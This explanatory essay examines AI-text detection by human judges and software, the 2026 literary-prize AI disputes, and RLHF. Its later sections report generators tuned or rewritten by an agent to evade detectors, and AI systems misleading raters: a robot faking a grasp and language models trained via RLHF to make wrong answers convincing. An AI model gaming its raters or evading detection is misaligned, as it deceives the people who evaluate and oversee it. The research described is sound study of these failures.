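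The judges were non-expert workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the researchers did not select them for experience with AI writing. One group of 130 workers saw posts by the original GPT-4o, and a different group of 120 saw posts by the tuned version, both mixed with human posts from the same collection. Each worker also saw two AI posts with an obvious giveaway, such as the words "As an AI assistant". The researchers discarded everyone who called either of these posts human, which was more than a third of the workers, and kept 79 people in the first group and 77 in the second.

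Accuracy averaged 61.2% with the original model and 53.9% with the tuned one. Each score covered 28 posts, 15 of them human, so a worker who answered "human" every time would have scored 53.6%. The paper does not report hits and false alarms separately, so workers judging the tuned model may still have had a little skill or may only have tended to answer "human". If the workers flagged about half of the posts, their $d'$ fell from about 0.6 to 0.2.

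Tuning seems to have lowered the best judges' scores most. The paper reports standard deviations of 1.68 points for the original model and 0.82 for the tuned one, but these figures are too small to be standard deviations of individual scores, since luck alone would produce one of about 9 points on 28 posts. They are probably standard errors or variances. On either reading, individual scores had a standard deviation of 13 to 15 points with the original model, which is more than luck would produce, and 7 to 9 points with the tuned one, which luck could explain. Some workers were evidently good at recognising GPT-4o's usual style, but that skill helped little against the tuned version.

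The workers expected AI posts to be formal, grammatical and generic, with too many emojis and hashtags. Before tuning, emojis were an excellent cue: in a random pair of one AI post and one human post, the AI post was 92 percentage points more likely to have more emojis. After tuning, the difference was 5 points. For hashtags, the AI post went from 26 points more likely to have more to 29 points less likely, so a judge who still treated hashtags as a sign of AI would have labelled more human posts than AI posts as AI. The reversal may be exaggerated, since some of the archives had collected human posts by their hashtags. The tuned model's posts also contained swearing about as often as human posts did, although its training posts had passed OpenAI's content filter.

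### Imitations of famous authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) used much better qualified judges: 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts programmes in creative writing. These writers produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same from identical instructions, which contained 20 samples of the author's prose, a description of the style and a summary of the passage to write. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages used in the test.

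The 28 writers also served as readers but never judged their own work. Another 516 readers had college degrees but no special literary training. Each reader compared a human passage with an AI passage, without labels and without being asked which was which. To judge quality, they had to pick the better-written passage. To judge stylistic fidelity, they also saw the author's original and had to pick the closer imitation.

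The paper reports the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the AI text with the odds of choosing the human text. Every vote for one text is also a vote against the other, so the ratio counts the preference twice. If the AI text wins a share $w$ of comparisons, then

$$\text{OR} = \frac{w/(1-w)}{(1-w)/w} = \left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^2, \qquad w = \frac{\sqrt{\text{OR}}}{1+\sqrt{\text{OR}}}$$

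After fine-tuning, trained readers judging fidelity chose the AI text in 74% of comparisons, almost three times as often as the human text. The paper calls this an 8-fold preference, based on an odds ratio of 8.16, but the odds of choosing the AI text were the square root of that ratio, or 2.86 to 1.

| Readers and question | Odds ratio, three prompted models | AI wins | Odds ratio, tuned GPT-4o | AI wins | AI wins, prompted GPT-4o alone |
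|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, fidelity | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% | 32% |
| Trained, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% | 19% |
| General, fidelity | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% | 53% |
| General, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% | 62% |

The converted shares agree with the probabilities the paper gives for each model. The last column, taken directly from the paper, is the fairer baseline because the researchers tuned only GPT-4o. From that baseline, trained readers' opinion of the AI's writing improved by 39 points. General readers had liked it from the start, and their opinion improved by only 8 points.

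The set of authors also shrank from 50 to 30. For the 30 authors in both conditions, the AI's share of wins rose by a median of 34 points on fidelity and 13 on quality, but about seven in eight of those verdicts came from general readers. The researchers also had GPT-4o correct errors and awkward phrasing in the tuned texts, while at least one of the human texts still contained a typo.

The 58% for quality is less certain than its 95% confidence interval of 52 to 64% suggests. That interval accounts for each reader judging many pairs, but not for three trained readers judging each pair and usually agreeing. Allowing for that agreement widens it to roughly 49 to 67%. The 270 verdicts also covered only 30 AI passages, each compared with three human ones, which adds more uncertainty. The trained readers may therefore have been evenly split on quality after tuning, but the rise from 19% is much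 too large to be chance.

The trained readers agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges.

| | Trained, before tuning | Trained, after tuning | General, before tuning | General, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Quality | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Agreement among trained readers increased on quality but not on fidelity, though Chakrabarty and colleagues write that it increased without making this distinction. If the readers had lost their only cue and started guessing, they would have agreed less on quality. With a kappa of 0.67, two trained readers picked the same text about 84% of the time, so they still had shared reasons for their choices.

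### How much the clichés explain

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the disappearance of AI mannerisms, especially clichés. They measured cliché density, the percentage of a passage's words that belong to stock phrases. A language model listed candidate phrases, and a phrase counted only if two of the researchers independently marked it as a cliché.

The researchers also ran every passage through Pangram, a commercial detector that scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). Trained readers were less likely to choose passages with high scores. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of this penalty before fine-tuning and 1.3% afterwards, which was not statistically significant.

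This "detectability penalty" adds less than it seems to, because Pangram scored most human passages near 0 and most prompted AI passages near 1. Comparing low scores with high ones is therefore almost the same as comparing human texts with AI texts. Going from a score of 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of being chosen by 0.16 for fidelity and 0.13 for quality, the same odds ratios as in the table above. The 16.4% therefore means that clichés explain about a sixth of the trained readers' preference for human writing. Two other features of style bring the total to about a quarter, and the rest is unexplained.

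After tuning, hardly any AI passages had high AI-detection scores, so the data provide little evidence of whether readers would still have penalised such passages. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the tuned ones, an early sign that imitating an author's style makes AI text harder to detect. The 3% is one passage out of 30, so the true rate could be from under 1% to about 17%.

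The readers' comments suggest other possible reasons for their choices. In one comparison, a human writer and the prompted GPT-4o both imitated the American novelist Tony Tulathimutte in a scene where a man comes out to his family and friends by email. All three trained readers chose the human passage. They disliked the AI passage's strained comparisons, including one to an overcooked spaghetti noodle, and the way it spelled out what the scene meant. When the same human passage was compared with one from the fine-tuned GPT-4o, the vote was 3–0 for the AI passage. One reader called the human passage distant, another called it simple, and they praised the AI passage's humour and distinctive voice.

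The human passage seemed admirably restrained next to an overwritten one but flat next to a livelier one. Wu's choice-blindness experiment casts doubt on explanations like these, so researchers could test the role of clichés directly by removing them from the prompted passages, changing nothing else, and measuring how much the readers' preference shifted.

### A lost cue or better writing

Posts by the original and the fine-tuned GPT-4o are both AI-made, so their gold label for origin is the same. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 53.9% after fine-tuning, so the judges must have lost cues that used to work, unless the two groups of workers differed in ability.

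Quality has no such fixed label. The trained readers may have used machine-like phrasing as a sign of bad writing, and tuning may have removed that sign while leaving other weaknesses in place. Or the tuned model may have written better. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, approval $M$ went up, but the study did not measure real quality $G$ separately from the error $\varepsilon$.

Some of the evidence suggests that fine-tuning removed a cue the trained readers had relied on, machine-like prose. Before tuning, their verdicts on quality and fidelity were fairly closely correlated (0.64), as they would be if such prose had influenced both. After tuning, the correlation fell to 0.39. For general readers, who had been less bothered by machine-like prose, it fell only from 0.52 to 0.45.

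Better writing explains the greater agreement on quality, and the praise for particular features of the tuned texts, at least as well. The two explanations also overlap. A cliché is both a fault and a sign of AI, so cutting clichés improves a text whether an author or a model does it. In fiction, the impression that prose makes on a good reader is a large part of what quality means. Impression and quality would differ much more in medicine, where advice can become more pleasant to read without becoming safer.

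Fidelity is somewhat easier to interpret, because readers had the author's original in front of them. Copying probably wasn't the main reason for the AI's success. Phrases that also appear in the author's books made up 0 to 10% of the words in the tuned passages. For Ben Lerner, there was no overlap, and the AI still won 94% of comparisons across both groups of readers.

To help separate the two explanations for quality, researchers could insert the same contradiction into prompted and tuned passages and count how many readers notice it in each. If readers missed it more often in the tuned passages, the tuned style would be making faults harder to notice. Longer texts would also help, because readers can judge voice in 450 words but not whether a plot is coherent.

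The study also doesn't show whether the trained readers would have recognised the tuned passages as AI-made. A reader can prefer a text and still suspect a machine wrote it, and Pangram's failure to detect the passages doesn't mean a person would also miss them.

### Testing judges against a generator that changes

These experiments suggest a general procedure for adversarial testing of expert judges:

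1. Choose a panel and collect items with known labels, keeping enough in reserve for later rounds.
2. Measure the panel's hits and false alarms with the unmodified generator. For quality, measure caught errors and needless rejections.
3. Tune the generator to remove the cues that the panel relies on, and measure the same people again on new items.
4. Report both sets of scores.
5. Show the panel labelled examples from the tuned generator, and measure a third time on items they have not seen.
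6. Tune the generator against the retrained panel and repeat.

The drop between the first two measurements shows how much of the panel's skill depended on fragile cues, and the third measurement shows how much of the lost skill the panel can recover. Every round should include some items from the original generator, because a fall in scores on those items would point to tiredness or to a general change in how suspicious the judges are. Only a random half of the panel should see the labelled examples, so that testers can separate relearning from practice.

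Neither experiment completed the whole procedure with human judges. Dawkins and colleagues had gold labels but used different people for each version of the model. Chakrabarty and colleagues used the same 28 trained readers throughout but had no gold label for quality. Both teams tuned the model to imitate people, without using the judges' verdicts. The outputs of a generator tuned directly on those verdicts would probably be harder to judge. Such a generator would also resemble a model that a company has trained on people's ratings.

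A panel that fails this kind of test has clearly relied on cues that a generator can lose. A pass shows only that the panel held up against one generator tuned on a certain budget, so testers should report how much effort went into the tuning. Tuning that cost $26 was enough against crowd workers, but nobody knows how much it would take against Russell and colleagues' five readers. Judging is also expensive. Those five readers cost $14 per article, so three measurements of 60 articles each would cost about $2,500 before the second round began.

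### Relearning after the generator changes

Relearning can only work if some difference remains to be learned. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, state the limit for an even mix of human and AI texts that a judge sees one at a time:

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{1 + \text{TV}}{2}$$

TV, the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they don't overlap. At a TV of 0.2, no reader or detector could tell them apart with more than 60% accuracy.

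The social media posts had not reached that point. Dawkins and colleagues found that a detector trained on the original GPT-4o's posts was only 50.5% accurate on the tuned version's. After retraining on labelled posts from the tuned version, it reached about 72%, compared with 99.9% for a detector trained and tested on the original's posts. An accuracy of 72% requires a distance of at least 0.43, so the posts still contained cues that the crowd workers, who were right 53.9% of the time, were not using. Some of these cues may be too faint for a person to see. The retrained detector was of little practical use, since it caught only 13% of the tuned posts when its false alarm rate was held to 1%.

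Ren and colleagues tested detection software on sentences from scientific abstracts over three rounds. In each round, an AI agent looked for a way of rewriting AI text that would get past the latest detector. One detector's training data included labelled examples of all the earlier rewriting methods, but not the newest one. In the last round, it caught 49% of the AI sentences, and its overall accuracy was 69.3%.

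Another detector kept learning from the texts it judged, without being told which were AI-made. Texts from one generator tend to resemble one another, so they stand out as a group even when each would pass as human on its own. The detector looked for a boundary that kept writing known to be human on one side and put as much of a batch of new texts as possible on the other. It caught 99% of the AI sentences in the last round and reached 94.4% accuracy.

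The published figures imply that both detectors falsely flagged about 10% of human sentences. If one sentence in ten were AI-made, only about half of the better detector's flags would be correct. Part of its advantage came from receiving samples of the newest AI text before classifying sentences. When Ren and colleagues withheld those samples, the agent defeated it as well.

People can sometimes use batches in the same way. Ren and colleagues mention two professors who asked students to admit to forbidden use of AI and noticed the phrase "sincerely apologize" in an unusually large share of the replies. A single apology with that phrase would not have indicated AI use. An editor who reads 50 submissions together could notice similar repetition, although Ren and colleagues tested only software. Reading in batches would help less if each submission came from a differently tuned model, as with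 the 30 author-specific versions of GPT-4o.

A new model can also evade a detector without being designed to. OpenAI released GPT 5.4 in March 2026, and in tests by Ren and colleagues, Pangram recognised only 34% of GPT 5.4's abstracts as wholly or partly AI-made, although it had been nearly perfect on older models. It improved greatly after an update in May. Pangram's makers had reported at the time that it caught 99.5% of GPT 5.4's texts. The difference may come from the length of the texts or the instructions given to the model.

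Human writing also changes, which is harder to correct for. Ren and colleagues trained a detector on abstracts from 2010, before language models could have written any. It falsely flagged 14% of human sentences from 2010 as AI, and 27% of those from 2020. A version that kept learning from new texts stayed at about 10%, but it was worse at catching AI text. Judges who study new AI writing but keep an old idea of how people write could also mistake human writing for AI. To avoid this, they would need recent texts known to be written by people, and since 2022 those have been hard to get without paying writers and checking how they work.

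## Literary prizes in 2026: judges, detectors and drafts

Unlike Chakrabarty and colleagues, literary juries don't know which of the texts they read were written by a model. In 2026, critics accused authors honoured by three prizes of using AI. The writers at the centre of the disputes, Jamir Nazir, Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza and Thélyson Orélien, all deny it. The Commonwealth Short Story Prize and the Caine Prize for African Writing reviewed how their winners had worked and cleared them, while the Académie Goncourt in France removed Orélien's novel from its longlist. An outsider can't determine who wrote these texts from the public evidence, but can assess how strong each kind of evidence is.

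### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, received 7,806 entries in 2026. Readers from the literary world prepared a longlist, and a panel of experts from each region chose five regional winners. At least seven people read each winning story, according to the Foundation's statement on the affair, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026).

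The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Nazir, who is from Trinidad. Literary Hub's *A prize-winning story published in Granta was (very likely) written by AI* reported that the judges praised its "precise yet richly evocative" language. They also praised the "confidence and restraint of its voice". The magazine *Granta* published it with the other regional winners on 12 May.

Six days later Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who works on AI and innovation, wrote on Bluesky that a fully AI-generated story seemed to have won. Other readers pointed to the story's dashes and repeated "not this, but that" descriptions. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) counted about 28 dashes in 3,385 words and asked how many would be too many. According to Scroll.in, a computer science professor also traced several of the story's phrases to online fan fiction.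 A language model could have learned the phrases there, but so could a person, and short phrases also recur by coincidence.

Much of the evidence came from Pangram, the detector that Chakrabarty and colleagues had used. It classified all of Nazir's story and all of one by John Edward DeMicoli of Malta as AI-generated. It also flagged part of a story by Sharon Aruparayil of India, but did not flag the other two regional winners' stories. Aruparayil denied using AI at any stage and supplied Google Docs timestamps, according to Newswav's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*. The Foundation said that all the shortlisted writers had told it they had used no AI.

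*Granta* asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about the story and got the answer that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Desai and colleagues found that the best current models are good at recognising AI writing. But the error rate of asking a chatbot once is unknown, and the answer may depend on how the question is worded. *Granta*'s Sigrid Rausing said that the judges might have given a prize to "AI plagiarism", and that perhaps nobody would ever know.

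The Foundation at first said that it had to operate on trust until a reliable detection tool existed. In a month-long review, it then discussed the creative process with all five regional winners and examined their drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. On 22 June Farook announced that the Foundation was satisfied that AI had not written the stories. It had not used a detector, partly because of concerns about consent and unpublished work. That is a weak reason for the five winners, since *Granta* had already published their stories and other people had run them through Pangram. Farook also said that detectors can't provide conclusive evidence on their own, which is a better reason, though inconclusive evidence can still be useful.

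On 30 June the Foundation named Nazir the overall winner. In Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), Nazir says he wrote six or seven drafts, often dictating to his phone and refining each line before starting the next. *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize. Its board decided to stop entering publishing partnerships in which the magazine lacks editorial control, according to ITWeb Africa's *AI authorship ends Granta's partnership with Commonwealth short story*.

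### The Caine Prize

Kundizeza, a Zimbabwean writer, won the Caine Prize in October with "The Blue Fighter", about a father who spends his family's money on exotic fish during hyperinflation. Days later, Vauhini Vara suggested in *The Atlantic* that the story was AI-made. According to *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026), the AI detector Pangram had flagged all of it except an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza replied that the story drew on his own life, and that a writer can change style and improve a great deal in five years.

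The exception for the poem shows that Pangram wasn't simply flagging every line. But poems differ from prose in many ways, so the exception is weak evidence about who wrote the rest.

The Caine Prize opened a review on 11 October and published the result a month later. According to its *Press* page, the reviewers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that had first published the story. An independent digital forensics investigator analysed the metadata of the drafts, four Word documents representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing. Kundizeza had worked on the story from April to June 2025 and had corresponded at length with the poet who inspired it. The review found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story, and the award stood. From 2027, publishers who submit stories and all shortlisted writers must make a declaration about AI, and judges will receive guidance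 on raising concerns.

### The Goncourt longlist

On 2 September the Académie Goncourt put *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was That or Die"), a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Orélien, on a longlist of 16 for France's most prestigious literary prize. In mid-September an anonymous X account accused Orélien of having AI write nearly all of the novel, and a Pangram analysis added to the suspicion. Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) reports that Pangram's maker had no doubt that the text contained AI writing, but acknowledged that a statistical analysis leaves some uncertainty.

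Orélien told the newspaper *Libération* that he was compiling a dossier to prove he had written the book, and his publishers defended him. On 25 September the Académie removed the novel. It cited plagiarism by the author, which it said had just come to light, and the "converging results" of several analyses suggesting that the book was in all likelihood largely the product of AI (statement in English in Murua, 2026, *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy*). Orélien then declined to comment. One member of the Académie, Pascal Bruckner, publicly opposed the decision. Since the Académie gave both reasons, we don't know whether it would have acted on the detector results alone.

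The Académie's president, Philippe Claudel, later defended the decision in an RTL interview, *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026), saying that everything had converged, whichever detector was used. Detectors trained on similar texts can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it sounds.

RTL's *De l'IA cachée dans les romans du Goncourt ?* (2026) reports that by 6 October someone had also run the eight novels on the next list through Pangram. Philippe Jaenada won the prize on 3 November. The next day he described on the radio how he had used AI in the winning novel, according to Euronews' *Winner of France's top literary prize admits using AI for novel* (2026). Blick's *Polémique au Goncourt* (2026) reports that he calls this use limited and playful and denies heavy use. In September the Académie had said that it did not endorse "in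 any way" the creation of texts with the help of AI. A rule that strict would be hard to enforce with a detector, because a few AI-generated lines may hardly change the result for a whole novel.

### What the judges were judging

The juries judged quality, so their praise is good evidence that a text pleased experienced readers, but not that a person wrote it. Chakrabarty and colleagues' trained readers, for example, often preferred the fine-tuned model's writing. People who often edit AI text can be very good at recognising it, but prizes don't usually choose judges for that skill.

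Judges can also be wrong about merit. New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026) argues that the dispute over who wrote Nazir's story misses the point, because the judges should have marked it down for reading like AI writing, whoever the author was. The novelist Marlon James made a similar complaint about the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". Merit has no gold label, and seven readers with similar tastes may all overrate the same story.

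The critic Lina Abushouk, quoted in Global Voices, thinks juries expect postcolonial fiction to follow a formula of dense atmosphere and images of poverty and endurance. A language model can reproduce the formula because so many texts already follow it. If Abushouk is right, a jury could favour AI writing without meaning to. But human writers who have learned what prizes reward would produce similar prose, and readers who take the formula as a sign of AI would wrongly accuse them.

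### How often detectors are wrong

A detector can show whether a text's wording is more like AI writing or human writing. A score of "100%" from Pangram means that it classified the whole text as AI-made, not that the verdict is certain.

Epoch AI tested three detectors in a study published in July 2026. It collected 495 human passages of about 500 words from 99 authors, all from before ChatGPT and divided equally between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then each wrote two passages per author, one imitating the style of five sample passages by that author and one from only a basic prompt, such as a request for a story about a lost dog.

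| Detector | False alarms, human text | Misses, basic prompt | Misses, imitation | Misses, imitated fiction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) | 1 of 99 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) | 2 of 99 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) | 5 of 99 |

Most of Pangram's and GPTZero's misses, and more than half of Originality.ai's, were imitations of scientific writing, so detectors from different companies can have the same weakness. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a hit would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations to about 6% and GPTZero's to about 9%.

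For fiction, the false alarms are more worrying than the misses. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms were in fiction, where it wrongly flagged about one human-written passage in ten.

The low miss rates for fiction apply to a model given five samples of an author's prose. Epoch AI did not test fine-tuning, manual editing or paraphrasing tools, and an earlier version of Pangram missed nearly all the passages that Chakrabarty and colleagues generated with fine-tuned models. A low score is therefore weak evidence of a human author if someone may have used one of these methods.

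An earlier audit also favoured Pangram. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared it with GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open-source detector. Pangram's rates of missed AI text and false alarms were both close to zero, even on passages of 50 words or fewer and on text disguised by "humanizer" tools. They suggest that users first decide what error rate they can tolerate. Pangram was the only detector that could keep false alarms to 0.5% without losing accuracy. That rate may be acceptable for a class of 30 students, but it would allow 39 false accusations if people had written all 7,806 entries to the Commonwealth prize.

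### From 495 passages to one story

Making no errors on 495 passages doesn't prove that a detector never makes any. If its false alarm rate is $f$ and the passages are independent, the chance of a clean result is $(1-f)^{495}$. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-f)^{495} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/495} \approx 0.6\%$$

At that rate, a prize that screened 7,806 human entries would wrongly flag about 47 of them. Among five human winners, it would wrongly flag about one in every 33 such contests. These are worst-case figures, since the true rate may be much lower.

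They are not quite the worst, however, because each author supplied five passages. A detector that mistakes one passage by an author for AI writing will probably mistake the others too, so 495 passages give less information than one passage from each of 495 authors would. The table shows how far the bound rises if we count each author only once, and if we then count only the 33 fiction authors. The last column gives the chance that a flagged text is AI-made when the false alarm rate is at the bound, assuming that one text in ten is AI-made and that the detector catches 99% of those.

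| What counts as one test | Upper bound on false alarms | False flags in 7,806 human entries | False flags in five human winners | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each passage (495) | 0.6% | 47 | 0.03 | 95% |
| Each author (99) | 3.0% | 233 | 0.15 | 79% |
| Each fiction author (33) | 8.7% | 677 | 0.43 | 56% |

Thirty-three authors are too few to rule out that Pangram flags 8.7% of human fiction, though nothing suggests that it does. Epoch AI also notes that its human passages are not fully independent.

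Prize winners are also not a random sample of entries. If judges like a style that a detector associates with AI, false flags will be more common among winners than among all entries. However, a complete story gives a detector more text than a 500-word passage does, which should reduce its errors.

Pangram flagged three of the five Commonwealth winners. If humans wrote all five, that result would be extremely unlikely for a detector with a 0.6% false alarm rate and independent errors. Either AI had some part in at least one of the flagged stories, or Pangram makes far more errors on this kind of fiction than on Epoch AI's passages. The Foundation rejected the first explanation after its review. Checking the second would require testing Pangram on similar human-written stories.

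### Caribbean and African English

Epoch AI chose well-known authors with a lot of freely available work and did not report results by nationality or variety of English. A detector may make more errors on varieties that were rare in its training data. The test used only English texts, so it does not establish how high the error rate could be for a French novel like Orélien's.

*The Atlantic* defended its article in NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), saying that Pangram had rated all 25 previous Caine winners as fully human and Kundizeza's story as almost entirely AI. The magazine argued that raising the possibility that Pangram was right was in the public interest. Earlier winners of the same prize are a much better comparison than American bloggers would be, and their ratings are some evidence that Pangram does not routinely flag African prize fiction.

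But by the same formula, correct results on only 25 stories are compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 11%. Most of these stories also date from before ChatGPT, and Pangram may have seen some of them during training. The results don't measure how often Pangram errs on what people write now. False alarms can rise as human writing changes, as they did in Ren and colleagues' tests.

There is similar evidence from the Commonwealth prize. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, reports that Pangram analysed every winning story since 2012 and found AI use in those by Nazir and two other writers. New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026) mentions two flagged winners from 2025, so the total may be higher. Either way, Pangram passed nearly all the earlier winners, so the prize's usual style is presumably not enough to trigger a flag. Kejera still objects to the analysis because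 nobody asked the writers for permission and because detectors have a record of bias against "non-standard" English.

Detectors' record of mistaking non-native speakers' English for AI writing comes mainly from older software. In 2023 a Stanford researcher found that many detectors consistently made this mistake. One likely cause is that some detectors measure how predictable the words are, and people writing in a second language tend to choose common words. Pangram doesn't use predictability. GPTZero still does, though it made no false alarms in Epoch AI's test. According to NPR, most studies of Pangram have found no false alarms on non-native English.

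Neither finding applies easily to these disputes. Many Caribbean and African authors grew up with English, and a prizewinning story has little in common with a language learner's essay. To show that a detector's false alarm rate on Caribbean fiction is below 0.5%, a tester would need to run it on about 600 stories by different authors, all known to be human-written, without a single false alarm. No such test appears to have been published.

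Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, told NPR that people who deny the bias are lying, and added, "I'm not afraid to come out and say it is racism." She says that publishing has always been racist and that people are now using the technology to police Black writers' humanity and intelligence. Evidence that Pangram is accurate does not rebut her charge, because people decide which texts to check. If critics check ten times as many stories by Black writers as by white ones, an unbiased detector will produce ten times as many false accusations against Black writers. Checking every winner of one prize avoids that problem within the prize, but people still choose which prizes to check. Nobody seems to have counted how many winners of other prizes have been checked.

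### What drafts and timestamps can show

Drafts can show that a text existed in a rougher form on a certain date and changed over time, which neither a jury nor a detector can establish from the finished story. This evidence does not depend on style, so a writer whose prose resembles a chatbot's can still use it as a defence.

Drafts and file records can mislead in both directions. Someone can retype a chatbot's text by hand, ask it for clumsier "early drafts", or change a computer's clock before saving a file. Word's count of editing time rises while a document is open, even if nobody is composing. If the Caine Prize's figure of up to 27 hours comes from that count, it is an upper limit on the time Kundizeza spent writing. An honest author who overwrote one file for months or wrote by hand may have little to show. Nazir's method of dictating a few lines at a time into a phone could also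 leave an unusual record.

Records that someone else held before the accusation are harder to fake. Google sets the times in a Google Docs history, and a correspondent keeps a separate copy of every email. The publisher's documents and the evidence of the exchange with the poet may strengthen the Caine Prize's file more than the Word metadata does. But even a genuine record can't prove that the words came from the person at the keyboard, so it doesn't work like the signature on a medical scan.

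The Caine Prize found no evidence of AI use, whereas the Commonwealth Foundation made the stronger claim that it was satisfied there had been none. Both organisations had an interest in the outcome. The Caine Prize hired an independent investigator to examine the metadata, while Farook's statement mentions no outside examiner. Neither statement includes the drafts, so other people can't check the conclusions.

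If a writer spent months on a story and then had a chatbot rewrite the sentences, the writer would have genuine drafts and Pangram would correctly give the final text a high score. Nothing public shows that either winner did this. But a prize would have to decide whether its rules allow it, and a declaration that the work is "original" may leave that unclear.

Researchers have measured error rates for detectors, but apparently not for reviews of drafts. A tester could ask some writers to produce stories unaided and others to use AI and forge the drafts, then give both sets to investigators who don't know which is which. The share of forgeries that the investigators cleared would show how reliable a clearance is.

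### When to use a detector

The New Statesman's *Art against the machine* proposes that prizes run candidates through software such as Pangram and have human experts investigate any story it flags. The earlier arithmetic suggests screening only the shortlist. Screening thousands of stories could wrongly exclude dozens of writers, who would never learn why. Screening a shortlist would produce few false flags, and the prize could ask the flagged writers for drafts before announcing anything. Asking every shortlisted writer for drafts would be fairer still, because the request would not be an accusation.

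Results depend heavily on the choice of detector. For *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026), the Authors Guild, which represents professional writers in the US, tested five detectors on ten of its own articles from 2022 or earlier. Pangram rated every article 0% AI and Originality.ai rated none above 1%, but ZeroGPT rated an obituary of Joan Didion 66% AI and Sidekicker.ai rated every article at least 71%. Ten articles are enough to expose a bad detector, but a perfect result on ten is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 26%.

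The Guild advises publishers never to cancel a contract or withdraw a book because of an accusation or a detector result alone. It also wants them to disclose their methods, track their tools' accuracy, and give authors a full opportunity to defend themselves.

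## Training on approval: a disputed experiment on misleading answers

Nothing suggests that anyone tuned a generator to please the prize juries, but companies routinely tune chatbots to please people by training them on ratings of their answers. In a 2024 experiment, such training made wrong answers much more convincing but hardly raised the share of correct ones. A later reanalysis found serious flaws in how the researchers had trained their models, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary training than it first seemed.

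### How ratings become a reward

RLHF turns people's ratings into changes in a generator in three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts the choices.
3. The generator writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. People read few of these answers, if any.

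Developers seldom report how reliable the ratings are. Jafari and colleagues, whose three psychiatrists disagreed so much, cite a review that found that most major RLHF papers report no statistics on agreement between raters.

In the usual version of step 2, the reward model's scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ predict the raters' choices as follows:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

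Suppose raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 60% of the time. The reward model will then score the confident answer about 0.41 higher. Step 3 normally includes a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting from the original model. Training that reaches its optimum under this penalty multiplies the odds of the confident answer by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold. A generator that used to write the two answers equally often would then write the confident wrong one 98% of the time, even though raters preferred it only 60% of the time.

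Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on non-experts' choices between pairs of short clips. In an early example of misleading behavior, one robot was supposed to grasp an object but, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The two look alike on flat video, so the raters rewarded both. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

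### Three rewards and the gaps between them

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether something similar happens with language models. Their paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. They distinguish three rewards, which took these forms in their two tasks:

| Reward | Reading task | Programming task |
|---|---|---|
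| True correctness, $R^*$ | The answer matches the choice of three to five people who had no time limit | The program passes every test for the problem, 34 on average |
| Human rating, $R^{\text{human}}$ | A judge agrees with the answer within 3 minutes | A judge calls the program correct within 10 minutes |
| Training proxy, $R^{\text{train}}$ | A reward model's score | The program passes the two easiest tests |

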